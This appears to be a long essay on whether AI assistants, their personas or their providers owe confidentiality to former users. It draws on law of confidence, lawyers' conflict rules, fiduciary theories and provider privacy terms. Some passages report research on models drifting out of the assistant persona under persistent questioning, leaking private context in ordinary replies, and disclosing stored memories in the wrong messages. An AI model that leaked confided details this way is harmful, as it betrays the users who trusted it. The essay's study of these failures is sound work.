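Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, asks what people recognise when they call an unfamiliar text "so Claude". Loi tentatively answers that they recognise a stable pattern of dispositions, comparable to David Gilmour's guitar style. Experienced listeners can hear that style in a solo they don't know, and other guitarists can copy it. The style is real, but it is not an individual that goes on existing between concerts. In the same way, one character could appear in several models. Loi offers this as a hypothesis, which would need support from tests in which readers judge texts without knowing their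 source. If it is correct, the character survives the end of Mara's session only as a style does, and a style, unlike a guitarist, cannot owe anyone anything.

An office, such as that of a club's treasurer, may be a better comparison. A new treasurer has to deal with the debts and promises of earlier treasurers without having personally agreed to any of them. Perhaps a character is like the office, and each new instance like a new treasurer.

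The comparison works for general rules. A developer could train every instance of a character to treat whatever past users confided as confidential. Suppose the provider later runs the same model, under the same character, to search old chats for people who might want a loan. That instance would see what Mara wrote. If the training worked, it might leave out her diagnosis, or tell the staff that she had mentioned it only to get a contract drafted. This is the clearest case in which something inside the AI could protect a former user. The protection would be weak, because the company could instruct the instance to carry on or use another program.

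The comparison works less well for particular promises. A new treasurer receives the club's books, but a new instance does not receive earlier conversations unless software loads them. If the assistant had promised Mara never to help her partner with the contract, the instance that answered the partner would have no record of the promise.

Beckmann and Butlin describe a *model-persona* view, on which both instances might still belong to one mind. On this view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce its behaviour whenever a particular persona, such as the helpful assistant, is active. They compare this to Chanda, an engineer in the television series *Pantheon* whose captors upload his mind, run several copies at once and wipe their memories every day. Each copy has the same skills and temperament, and it seems natural to call all of them Chanda.

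Suppose Chanda promises on Monday to keep a colleague's secret, and on Tuesday he remembers nothing. Forgetting a promise does not cancel it, so if someone tells him about it, it seems fair to expect him to keep it. By this reasoning, Mara could hold a new instance to an old promise by pasting in the earlier chat. But her partner could paste in a forged chat, and the instance could not tell the difference without access to the provider's records.

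Beckmann and Butlin concede that the lack of memory between conversations is a significant disadvantage of the view. The view also depends on personas forming separate regions in a model's internal activity instead of shading into one another, and the evidence for this is limited. In one study they discuss, Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles, such as librarian, ghost and demon. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation in internal activity across these roles. The main dimension ran from the helpful assistant to more fantastical characters. When a user kept asking about the model's own experience, the model drifted steadily away from the assistant end. A promise of confidentiality that rests on the character could therefore fail if a persistent user draws the model out of character.

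The model-persona view suits Owen's case better than Mara's. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a user who loses an account, starts again with the same model and gradually brings back the old personality. They find it natural to say that the user has partly recovered the companion they knew. Owen might feel the same. But the recovered companion would have no record of his divorce or of telling him it would always be there.

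A developer can also move a character to a new model. The model-persona view would count this as a new mind, even if the character's name and declared values stayed the same. An office survives a change of holder because an institution maintains it, and that institution usually owes the debts. When a treasurer resigns, the club still has to pay its suppliers, and rewriting the treasurer's job description doesn't cancel the debt. If an AI character is like an office, the institution is the company that develops it, so the character's standing commitments to past users are the company's.

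### Could an AI have something to lose?

Arbel and colleagues want the law to penalise AIs directly as well as the people behind them. They argue that companies cannot supervise every decision an agent makes, just as Walmart cannot foresee every crime an employee might commit. But a court would first have to know which AI to punish. Anthropic's "Claude" could mean the model, one customised version of it or a single conversation.

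Their solution is the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company run by AIs and owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The AIs in charge would need its money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid paying damages. But Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

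An A-corp that kept Mara's records could meet all four conditions, but because it was a corporation. It would outlast the AIs running it, control the records and have assets for a court to seize. A-corps are meant for harm that agents cause without anyone's direction. One might be useful if an agent emailed Mara's plans to her partner on its own initiative, but it adds little when a company's managers decide to search old chats for advertising purposes.

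### Loyal AI as a duty or a design goal

Most proposals for "loyal" or "fiduciary" AI that seem to give the assistant itself a duty to the user are about how companies should build it.

In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) call an AI system loyal to the extent that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes them visible and puts users' interests first. They want designers to remove clear conflicts, disclose any that remain, and let users or auditors see the system's goals. They also think an AI could be more loyal than a doctor or lawyer, because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. Such an AI would have one less source of temptation, but it would also have nothing to lose from a sanction. The conflicts that worry them come from the maker's interests, as when an assistant steers users towards products its maker profits from.

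Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, define a fiduciary AI as one that upholds duties owed by the people or company operating it. In their procedure, designers and auditors identify the setting the system works in, whose interests it serves, what those interests are and how to combine them when they differ. They then check whether the system serves those interests loyally and carefully. The paper also lists duties that the law might one day impose on companies that process data, including collecting as little data as possible and disposing of it properly. Proper disposal, which is up to the company, would help Mara more than anything an assistant could do after her session.

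*Who Does Your AI Work For?* is less consistent. It describes a conversational agent's duty to protect what users tell it, but answers the objection that a tool cannot have duties by saying that the standard need not literally apply to the agent and could apply to the companies that design and deploy it. Of these proposals, only the one by O'Keefe and colleagues would clearly impose duties on the AI. That proposal is mainly meant to make agents obey the kinds of law that people must already obey, while Mara's claim is more personal because it depends on what she confided and to whom.

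Design goals can still protect users. An assistant that keeps sensitive facts out of shared notes is better for Mara than one that doesn't, whether or not it owes her anything. But if it fails, her complaint is against the company for building or running it badly, whereas Rife could say that Cicero himself had betrayed him.

The distinction also affects how an assistant should answer if Mara asks it to keep her illness secret. A simple "yes" would mislead her, because the instance cannot control what happens to the log, and she would probably take it as a promise from the company. The assistant would do better to offer to leave the illness out of any notes and tell her that the company keeps a record of the chat.

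## Does the duty fall on the company that runs the AI?

Unlike the instance, the model or the character, Mara's provider can control what happens to her log after she closes the window. Its staff can open the log, the company decides who else may see it, and she can sue the company.

Keeping the log is also largely the company's choice. According to the New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*, what a provider retains after a reply depends on its policies and on which product the customer uses. Anthropic, for example, offers business customers an option called Zero Data Retention, under which it discards their inputs as soon as it processes them. Mara may want her chat saved so she can reopen the draft. But a company that offers Zero Data Retention to some customers cannot claim that the technology forces it to keep other customers'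 chats.

Control alone doesn't create a special duty, but the provider also invited Mara to confide. The provider might answer that an email company stores millions of secrets without becoming anyone's confidant, and that lawyers have long kept client files in the cloud without treating that as disclosure. An email host, though, doesn't suggest a notice period, as an AI might. The New York City Bar Association discusses this comparison but notes that AI systems, unlike email, exist to engage with the substance of what people write.

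The company could also object that nobody there heard Mara's secret. The AI instance she talked to has stopped running, and perhaps no employee will ever open the log. Similar situations have come up in law before.

### Secrets that nobody present was told

If duties to a former client bar one lawyer in a firm from taking a case, the ABA's Model Rule 1.10 usually bars the lawyer's colleagues too, even if they have never heard of the client. The official comments call a firm "essentially one lawyer" for this purpose. The rule has exceptions, such as when a firm screens off a lawyer who has just joined.

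Under the same rule, if the lawyer who served a client has left and the firm no longer represents that client, the firm may oppose the client even in the same matter, unless a remaining lawyer has confidential information that matters to the case. Under the comments to Rule 1.9, courts should infer that a lawyer with general access to all of a firm's files knows what is in them, so a firm can't defend itself just by saying that nobody opened the file. If we compare Mara's instance to the lawyer who has left, the provider remains bound while its staff can still read her log. The comparison shows how an organisation can owe a duty because of what one part of it learned, though it doesn't prove that engineers have a lawyer's duties, since they haven't taken on a lawyer's responsibilities.

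A lawyer who practises alone may have no colleagues to take over when they die. In Formal Opinion 92-369 (1992), the ABA's ethics committee advised such lawyers to arrange for another lawyer to look after their files. The second lawyer does not represent the clients, and so should read only enough of each file to identify the client and see whether anything is urgent. That lawyer owes the clients confidentiality even though they never chose him or her.

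By that standard, provider staff should open an old chat only when they must. OpenAI logs each access, but it lets staff open chats to improve its models unless the user has opted out. A lawyer looking after a dead colleague's files could not read them to improve the lawyer's own practice.

English law extends the duty further. In *Coco v A.N. Clark*, a 1960s dispute over a moped engine design, Justice Megarry held that a claim for breach of confidence normally has three elements. The information must be confidential in nature, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that imply an obligation of confidence, and the recipient must have used it without permission, to the detriment of the person who gave it. He left open whether detriment is always necessary. The circumstances imply an obligation if a reasonable person in the recipient's place would have realised the information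 was given in confidence.

In the *Spycatcher* case, the British government tried to stop newspapers from reporting the contents of memoirs that Peter Wright, a former British intelligence officer, had published abroad. The House of Lords refused a permanent ban in 1988 because the book was already available around the world. But Lord Goff explained that a duty of confidence can bind anyone who obtains information knowing it to be confidential, even if nobody confided in them. One of his examples was a passer-by who picks up a private diary that someone has dropped in a public place.

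On this principle, the stranger who finds Mara's log on a train, a contractor who reviews it, or a company that buys the provider may have a legal duty to keep it confidential. The duty doesn't require a long relationship or a promise. American courts recognise a narrower version, mostly against doctors, banks and others in established positions of trust, so Mara might have a better claim in London than in Ohio.

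The provider might argue that it refused her confidence in advance. Google asks people not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see, and OpenAI gives a similar warning. These warnings weaken the claim that users confide on the company's invitation, but they also show that the companies know people enter confidential information. Christakis cites the European Data Protection Board's view that warnings are not enough when a product keeps inviting disclosure, because they risk shifting responsibility onto users. A reasonable person who built an assistant to ask about someone's plans would realise that many of the answers were given in confidence, even if a privacy notice warned against it.

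### From control to loyalty

The law on breach of confidence protects what Mara disclosed. Lange's argument, if it succeeds, would give users considerably more protection. Lange starts by observing that a conversation with an AI involves three parties, because the developer decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. *Governing AI Agents* applies the law of agency to the AI, whereas Lange applies fiduciary principles to the company behind it.

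The developer's choices affect important interests, such as users' time, attention, mental health and ability to make decisions. Users are vulnerable to these choices because they cannot inspect the training data or the tests to check whether the system is working in their interest, and because changing the settings or leaving does not protect them from decisions already made. Over weeks and months, they also come to rely on the developer as they share more about themselves, customise the assistant and perhaps grow attached to it.

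Lange, like Edelman, also requires an undertaking to act for the other person. AI companies rarely promise this explicitly, and their terms may deny it. But an assistant built to advise or support people seems attentive, constant and concerned for their interests. Lange argues that the developer itself makes the undertaking by designing the assistant this way, and renews it in every conversation. Fiduciary law can hold people to such an undertaking even when a contract disclaims it.

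This is the weakest step. A hotel also trains its receptionists to seem attentive, and nobody thinks this makes it the guests' trustee. Lange can reply that receptionists do not ask guests about their marriages. On Lange's account, an undertaking is stronger when the system has a more sensitive purpose, invites more disclosure, and is meant to be used for longer. Owen's companion scores highly on all three, while a contract-drafting tool sometimes scores highly on disclosure but not on the other two.

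Where there is an undertaking, Lange derives four duties from it. *Loyalty* forbids the company from putting its own interests ahead of the user's. If the company trains an assistant to keep people talking because that makes money, it has a conflict of interest. It must remove the conflict if it can, and otherwise keep the conflict from influencing decisions, for instance by separating the team responsible for engagement from the team that shapes the assistant's behaviour. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

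The duty of *care* requires competent judgment, including a reasonable effort to find out whether users are being harmed. A company fails in this duty if it designs its systems so that it cannot see harm it ought to know about. It may, however, limit what it sees if it is genuinely doing so to protect privacy. Reviewers can tell these cases apart only if the company has documented its reasons.

*Good faith* concerns the company's reasons for using its power. Lange imagines a company that makes its assistant push back more often because it believes this is better for people. The company expects to lose business, announces the change in advance and harms nobody, yet it still imposes a view of the user's good that users never accepted. *Candour* requires the company to disclose important facts at the start and whenever they change. It also requires that the assistant not express commitments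 the company will not keep. Lange cites a study of the companion app Replika, in which posts about mental health in a user community rose roughly fivefold after an unannounced update changed how the companions behaved.

### A single evening, and a user who has left

Lange's account requires an extended relationship between the user and the developer, and a single session can be part of one. Lange thinks that someone who has used a general-purpose assistant for months, customised it and entrusted it with personal context meets this test through ordinary use. Mara's contract chat would fall within such a relationship if she had been asking the same service about her firm since the spring, but probably not if she opened an account that evening and never came back. It would be strange if her diagnosis deserved secrecy only in the first case. Breach of confidence avoids this result because a single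 disclosure is enough to create the duty.

Lange does not work out what happens when a user leaves, but the premises suggest an answer. Most of the company's discretion over Mara ends when she stops using the assistant. Its personality can no longer influence her, and there are no new conversations to check for signs of harm. But the company still has discretion over her records. She is at least as vulnerable to its decisions about them as before, and she still relies on it to keep them safe. So the company's duties should shrink to cover what it still holds. Loyalty would forbid it to exploit the log, and candour would require it to tell her about a leak or a new use of her words. Finn's theory led to a similar conclusion for different reasons.

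### Information fiduciaries

Lange's proposal is a narrower version of an older one. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that online companies that collect personal data should owe their users duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. Like doctors and lawyers, these companies know far more about the people they serve than those people know about them, and they encourage trust. Their duties would be lighter than a doctor's: a company that runs a search engine would not have to look after your health, but it could not win your trust and then use your data to manipulate you.

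Balkin was also concerned that American companies can argue that limits on what they do with data restrict their freedom of speech. He pointed out that the law already stops lawyers from selling their clients' secrets, and few people regard this as censorship. He later added that the duties should "run with the data", so that a company passing data on would have to ensure that the recipient was bound too. This suits former users because it ties the duty to the information rather than to a continuing relationship.

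Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Company directors already have fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. If a company earns its money by holding people's attention and showing them targeted advertisements, its users' interests conflict with its shareholders' every day. Doctors face temptations too, but medicine does not depend on keeping patients unwell. Khan and Pozen thought that a duty of loyalty strict enough to matter would forbid the business model, while a weaker one would mainly give the companies the good reputation of a profession. They also feared that the idea would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant firms.

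Balkin replied that directors must obey the law while pursuing profit, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders, just as pollution laws do. He wanted the duty to change business models and thought governments could enforce competition law as well. Lange also presents fiduciary duties as an addition to regulation, but concedes part of the objection, acknowledging that engagement metrics for commercial assistants may be so closely tied to what the developer trains the system to do that current methods struggle to separate the two.

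The objection about vagueness is less serious for former users. Perfect loyalty to a current user is hard to define, but it is fairly easy to tell whether a company sold an old log or mined it for advertising. The worry about incentives is more serious. A current user can at least threaten to cancel, but once Mara has left, the company loses none of her business by treating her records badly, and she is unlikely to notice. She therefore needs an enforceable duty more than a current user does.

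### What providers promise now

None of the large providers offers consumers a fiduciary's loyalty. The privacy researcher Jennifer King, whom Christakis quotes, told a congressional subcommittee in November 2025 that general-purpose chatbots "have no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to put users' well-being above their business model. The companies make more limited promises, and the table gives the main consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in late 2026.

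| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Stay until the user deletes them | User can delete them at any time | Expire after 18 months by default; user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes a chat | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that people have reviewed stay for up to 3 years |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days; no training | No training | 72 hours; no training |
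| Training on ordinary chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| Advertising | On the Free and Go plans | None | Chats do not select ads |

If automated systems flag a chat as breaking Anthropic's rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the risk scores for up to seven. It may also train on flagged chats even after a user has opted out, according to the July 2026 policy text preserved by ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. A court can also override any provider's deletion schedule, as one did with ChatGPT logs in 2025.

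Users may not realize that some of their choices affect how long a company keeps their chats. If a user allows Anthropic to train on her chats, the company may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training. Christakis found that in at least two of the five services he compared, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down once overrides an opt-out for the whole conversation.

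Many people ask companies to delete their data. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 739,248 at least in part.

The companies differ most on advertising. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that Claude remains free of advertisements. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that advertisements do not appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. Because that rule governs where an advertisement appears, it would not by itself stop an old chat about an illness from influencing an advertisement beside a later chat about holidays. However, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (version of 18 May 2026) adds that the company does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics of users.

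Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to select posts and advertisements on its platforms in most regions. It excludes certain topics from advertising, including health, religion, political views and trade union membership. MacRumors (2025) reported that users could adjust what they saw but not opt out. Meta's exclusions would cover Mara's diagnosis but not her plan to leave the firm. A company with these rules could use that plan to show her advertisements for business brokers, which her partner might see.

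These terms resemble a storage company's obligations more than a confidant's, because they limit who may look at the data and for how long but leave the company free to benefit from it. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive conversations that would bar training and advertising, strictly limit storage and human review, and use encryption to keep insiders out. Users would then depend less on the company's word. If Mara's provider offered this mode, much of its duty of confidentiality would be built into the product.

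### Terms that change after the conversation

Most of these promises can change. ConductAtlas recorded revisions to OpenAI's US privacy policy in May, June and September 2026. Mara disclosed her diagnosis under the terms that applied that evening, and it is not obvious that the company may apply later terms to that disclosure.

Some companies have treated old conversations differently from new ones. In 2025, Anthropic introduced training on consumer chats and five-year storage. It applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats (Anthropic, 2025) and gave existing users until 8 October to decide. Meta likewise left out conversations from before 16 December, according to MacRumors. OpenAI may use past chats to help select advertisements, and it gives no similar cut-off date.

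If Mara reopened her old chat to change the notice period, the word "resumed" might mean that the new terms covered everything she had typed a year earlier, including her diagnosis, as well as her new message. She would probably think she was agreeing to them only for the edit.

Companies' usual argument, that people accept new terms by continuing to use the service, fails for someone who has left. Mara no longer uses the service and may never read the email, so her silence does not meet Simmons's conditions for tacit consent. The argument is doubtful even for current users, and Lange argues that people cannot consent to a changed arrangement if they do not know about it. Google promises to tell users clearly if it ever starts using Gemini chats for advertising. This is better than not telling them, but notifying users does not give Google their permission.

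In 2004, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, of renting out customers' details after promising not to. It also accused the company of applying a revised privacy policy to data it had already collected. The settlement required the company to get customers' express consent before applying such a change to data it already held.

The same rule seems right for confidences. A company should need a former user's express agreement before it uses her old conversations in a new way for its own benefit. It shouldn't need permission for changes that only protect her, such as deleting chats sooner.

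### Operators, buyers and laptops

Suppose Mara had used a contract-drafting app that a small legal-technology firm built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model. The model company's consumer privacy policy would not cover her chat. Both companies' policies, as archived by ConductAtlas, exclude content they process for business customers, whose own agreements apply instead. The model company might have discarded her words within seconds while the firm kept them indefinitely, or both might have copies.

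Lange answers that the duties fall on whoever has control, and that companies which share control share the duties. In Mara's case, each company would have to protect the copies it holds. The operator would also have to tell Mara who else receives her words, because she dealt only with the operator and could not otherwise know whom to ask. Neither company could excuse its own leak by citing the other's contract.

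A business account could expose her more directly, because OpenAI allows administrators of such accounts to access users' content. If Mara drafted the contract on her firm's account and her partner was its administrator, he could open the chat and read about her illness and her plans. Both he and the provider would be acting within terms the firm had accepted. The most useful duty in this case is to tell her at the start, in a plain notice beside the text box, that the account's administrator can read what she types.

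A provider can also change hands. OpenAI reserves the right to show users' data to potential buyers and their advisers, and to transfer it to a successor in a sale or bankruptcy. Anthropic reserves a similar right. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the failed company's own policy forbade the transfer, but it offers little protection if the policy allowed it. Under Lord Goff's principle, a buyer who knew the chats were confidential would be bound as the seller was. Balkin's duties that run with the data would also bind the buyer where the law of confidence is weaker.

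Lawyers who sell a practice have to do more than this. Under Model Rule 1.17, the seller must write to each client. The client may take the file elsewhere, and the seller may presume consent to the transfer only after 90 days without a reply. The buyer must also be a lawyer, with the same duty of secrecy. An AI company could similarly give current and former users a chance to delete their chats before a sale. If the company failed with no buyer, someone would have to destroy the records or look after them, as with a dead lawyer's files.

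There may also be no company in control, because developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to run. If Mara ran such a model on her own laptop, the developer would never receive the log. Lange leaves these cases open, but an argument that starts from control implies that the developer would owe her no duty of confidentiality about that conversation. The developer would still wrong her if it had hidden code in the software that sent her words elsewhere. If she ran the model on a rented server, the company that owned the server would hold her text and have a custodian's duty to protect it.

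### When the complaint is about the AI

Suppose Mara's provider does everything that a duty about records could require. It keeps her log secret, never uses it for its own purposes and deletes it when she asks. Her partner then uses the same assistant, which finds him a way out of the contract. The company can truthfully tell Mara that it used none of her information and that it serves anyone who opens an account.

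She might answer that she objects to the adviser that helped her now helping him, and that she has no complaint about her records. A duty of loyalty on the company could cover this, but it would turn her complaint into one about how the company assigns its work, like the complaint of a client whose law firm has put a different lawyer on the other side. Her objection is more personal, like Rife's to Cicero.

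Candour partly answers the more personal complaint. If the company built the character to tell Owen that it would always be there for him, the company must either stand behind those words or stop the character from using them. If the same character later helps his former wife argue against him about their house, Owen could accuse the company of misleading him about whose side the character was on. He might feel that this misses the point, because he trusted the character, not the company, which he had hardly thought about. But if the character cannot owe anyone anything, it cannot have betrayed him, and the only party left to blame is the company, which encouraged him to think the character could owe him something.

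## May the same AI help someone else against a former user?

Mara's partner wants to get out of the contract that an AI drafted for her, and he asks the same AI how to do it. The official comments to the American rule on former clients cover almost exactly this case. The first comment, in the version published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, includes the example that a lawyer who drafted a contract for one client may not later try to rescind it for another. Rescinding a contract means undoing it and returning the parties to where they were before they signed.

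This ban applies even if the lawyer learned no secrets. Direct involvement in the transaction is enough, because the test in the comments is whether the lawyer has changed sides in that matter. Under the comments, a lawyer may still oppose a former client in a separate problem of the same type. For example, a lawyer who wrote many buyout clauses for Mara may challenge another of her buyout clauses if someone else wrote it.

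### Who drafted the contract?

The result depends on what we count as the lawyer. If the lawyer is the instance, the rule almost never applies, because the instance that answers the partner has never worked for Mara. The main exception would be a shared chat, for example if Mara and her partner had drafted the contract together in one session and he reopened it alone a year later to look for a way out. Under the first comment, a lawyer who acted for several clients in a matter also may not side with one of them after they fall out, unless they all consent.

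If the model counts as the lawyer, the rule applies constantly. The same weights that produced the contract would now be used to criticise it, so the model would have to refuse Mara's partner and everyone else whose opponent it had already helped in the same dispute. It would have to refuse even if Mara had used a contract-drafting app and her partner a general assistant, and neither knew that both ran on the same model. Yet the protection would last only until the provider replaced the model. The new model would have no former clients, so Mara's partner could ask again.

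The provider is a more sensible candidate because it outlasts its models and keeps the records. If we compare it to a firm whose lawyer has left, it may help the partner unless the session that helps him can access what remains of Mara's confidences. The comments on lawyers who change firms use a similar test. A lawyer who could open only a few clients' files is presumed to know only about those clients, though the firm has to prove it if someone objects. An instance that can read only its own conversation is much like that lawyer. Whether the provider may help the partner therefore depends on how well it keeps sessions apart.

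### How often would both sides use the same assistant?

Banning a model from helping anyone against a former user would affect many people. If a share *p* of the population uses one assistant, and people's choices are independent of who they later quarrel with, then both sides use it in *p*² of two-party disputes. At least one side uses it in 1 − (1 − *p*)² of them.

| Share of people who use the assistant | Disputes with a user on both sides | Disputes with a user on at least one side |
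|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 30% | 9% | 51% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |

The middle column understates how often the ban would affect users. Someone who asks the assistant for help in a dispute already uses it, so the chance that their opponent does too is *p*, not *p*². If 30% of people use the service, a rule against ever opposing another user would affect about 30% of those who bring it a dispute.

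The lawyers' rule is narrower, because it covers only the same or a closely related matter. Suppose that 30% of people use the assistant and a fifth of those users would consult it about any given dispute. Then 6% of people would consult it about the dispute, and both sides would do so in 0.36% of disputes. Out of a million disputes, that is 3,600, compared with 90,000 in which both sides use the assistant for any purpose.

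These numbers are probably too low because they assume that each side's use of the assistant is independent of the other's. Business partners and spouses tend to have similar habits, and one may have recommended the assistant to the other. If *r* is the correlation between the two sides' use, the share of disputes with a user on both sides becomes *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 30% and a modest *r* of 0.2, that share rises from 9% to 13.2%.

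Mara's provider would have trouble finding even 3,600 cases. A law firm searches a list of its clients and their opponents before accepting new work, but the provider has no such list. It would have to work out who "my business partner" was in Mara's chat, match him to an account, and repeat this for every user who mentioned a disagreement with anyone. Protecting people's confidences this way would require the provider to read far more of them than it does now.

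Suppose it found the match anyway. A lawyer could ask the former client for informed consent, but the provider couldn't ask Mara without revealing what her partner had told it in confidence, that he was trying to get out of the contract. If it refused to help him without explanation, he might guess that she had already consulted it. Law firms have the same problem when they turn clients away, but a firm could have many reasons to decline a case. A refusal from an assistant that helps with every other contract would reveal much more.

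A ban would also reward whoever asked first. Mara could shut her partner out of every leading assistant by sending each of them one message about the contract. He could choose from many thousands of lawyers, but there are only a few leading AI companies.

### Are separate sessions a better barrier than a law firm's?

KPMG's barrier failed in *Bolkiah* partly because the firm had set it up for that one case, among staff who moved between projects. Separate sessions avoid both faults. Every user's session is separate from the start, whether or not there is a dispute, and no instance moves from Mara's contract to her partner's or talks informally with another instance.

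They also leave better evidence than a lawyer's memory, because a provider's records could show that nothing loaded into the partner's session came from Mara's account. For two ordinary accounts with no shared memory, this is a better barrier than any law firm could build between two people.

The barrier only separates instances. A reviewer could still read both chats, and an engineer could search both logs, so the company needs the usual locks and access rules for its staff. The barrier also depends on product decisions. Providers deliberately let information through when they add memory, shared projects or a search of past chats, because users find them useful. A change to the default settings could weaken the barrier for millions of accounts at once, and most users would not notice.

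The contract legitimately crosses the barrier because the partner has his own copy. An instance that reads it might notice an unusually short notice period and generous terms for a departing partner, and suggest that whoever asked for them was planning to leave. This would be a good guess that any competent lawyer might make, and Mara took that risk when she sent him the draft.

A model can also leak private information more subtly. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ordinary replies can carry traces of private information in its context even when it refuses to reveal it. Mara's assistant had her diagnosis in its context when it wrote the contract. Probably no one could recover the diagnosis from one contract, but it may have affected the wording even though the contract doesn't mention it.

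### Is anything wrong with changing sides if no information crosses?

Lawyers have several reasons not to attack their own work, and most of them weaken when we apply them to an AI.

One reason to bar lawyers from changing sides is to remove a temptation. If they could later take a fee for breaking contracts they had drafted, they would have a reason to leave in weak clauses. The instance that drafted Mara's contract will not be around to collect a fee. Her provider could gain a little if bad contracts led to more disputes and more use of the service, but only by making its model draft badly on purpose. That would defraud every user, and a rule about changing sides would be a roundabout way to prevent it.

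Another is that a lawyer who joins the other side can no longer serve the first client. Lord Clinton could not keep using the solicitor who had left him for Earl Cholmondeley. But Mara can ask the same AI to defend the buyout clause on the same evening that her partner asks it to attack the clause. A human lawyer could not argue both sides wholeheartedly, because whatever they did for one client would affect what they could do for the other. Two instances of the AI can each argue a side wholeheartedly, provided that neither has access to the other's conversation.

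Mara might worry more about how the criticism would look. Her partner could show her the reply and tell her that even the AI that wrote the clause thinks it is worthless. The same criticism from her former lawyer would be damaging, because the lawyer would know what the clause was for and might be admitting a mistake. But the second instance has no information about why the first one chose those words, so its opinion deserves no more weight than one from a competitor's model. Many people would not realise this, so the partner's claim could still put pressure on Mara. The assistant could reduce that pressure by telling the partner that it can't see how the contract came about.

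The clause could be unfair to the partner, since Mara had help drafting it and he may have had none. If the assistant had to refuse to help him, its earlier help would give Mara an advantage he could not match. He might still do well to ask a different company's AI, because two instances of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. If the first instance misunderstood the law on notice periods, the second may well tell him that the clause is sound.

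Even a fiduciary standard would not clearly forbid such help. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* adopts a view of loyalty that rules out self-dealing, meaning profit at the client's expense, but does not imply "an unending commitment to the beneficiary". Its examples of conflicts involve the company's own interests. In one, a platform takes money from payday lenders and then advises users on small-business loans. A provider that charges Mara and her partner the same subscription and gives each of them its best answer is not self-dealing.

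If the barrier holds, it is ordinarily fine for the AI to help her partner. The lawyers' rule still makes sense for lawyers, because they can't help bringing what they learned from one client into their work for the next. An AI provider can come close to preventing this.

The case would be different if the service had promised to take Mara's side. Suppose an operator sells Mara an AI "advocate" for business disputes, tells her it will fight for her, and then sells the same service to her partner for the same dispute. She could complain that the operator had broken its word, even if the two sessions shared no information. Because the service is built around disputes, the operator could avoid this by asking each customer to name the other side. A general assistant that has made no such promise should just tell users plainly that it helps anyone who asks, including people they may be in dispute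 with.

### What do developers tell their models about other people?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells the assistant to consider the likely goals and preferences of third parties when it interprets an instruction. The assistant must not supply private or sensitive information about people, even if that information is available online. It should also treat private content from a user as confidential unless something shows that the content is meant to be shared.

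That last rule would help Mara if memory or a shared account brought her words into her partner's session. Ordinarily, the assistant would have nothing to withhold, and the rest of the document favours helping him. The assistant should assume good intentions and refuse only when a higher-ranking rule requires it. Looking for a lawful way out of a contract breaks no such rule, although forging Mara's signature on an amendment would. The assistant also may not warn her. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant may advise a user who is having trouble with a peer, but it must never contact the peer on its own initiative.

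The protection is weaker if the partner supplies the information himself. The assistant may translate, summarise or reformat sensitive material that a user provides, for example by turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. If Mara had mentioned her illness in an email to her partner, he could paste the email in and ask what it meant for the contract. The assistant would not be betraying her confidence, because she had told him herself.

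OpenAI also says that when someone probes for confidential material, a refusal should not confirm or deny that the material exists. Following this would be very hard for an assistant that turned the partner away because Mara had used it first.

Anthropic's document, Claude's Constitution, says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing their interests. This is a sensible standard if Mara's partner has Claude negotiate with her. It would forbid Claude to lie to her about the contract, but would not require it to hold back because it had once worked for her. Under both documents, she has the same claim to honesty and privacy as anyone on the other side of a contract.

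Models do not follow these documents perfectly. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures cover the whole document, so a model could do better or worse on privacy alone.

### Mara's own assistant may tell her partner

The tests that matter most to Mara concern memory. Her partner is more likely to learn her secret from her assistant than from his own, if hers has stored notes about her and later writes to him on her behalf. She might ask it to write him a message about holiday cover, and it might mention that she will be away for treatment.

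Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of mistake in *CIMemories*. They invented ten people and gave each an average of 147 personal details, such as an income, a health condition or a legal dispute. They gave a model all of a person's details as stored memories, then asked it to write messages to people such as a doctor, an employer or a landlord. Some details were necessary for one message and inappropriate for another. For example, a loan officer needs to know someone's income but not their blood pressure.

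They ran each task five times. Of the details that a model should sometimes withhold, they measured the percentage it revealed at least once in the wrong message. Among the eight models, GPT-4o revealed the least (14.8%) and Qwen-3 32B the most (69.1%). GPT-5 revealed 25.1%, and Claude 4 Sonnet 44.4%. But GPT-4o was also cautious with details that its messages needed, including only 44% of them, compared with 57% for GPT-5.

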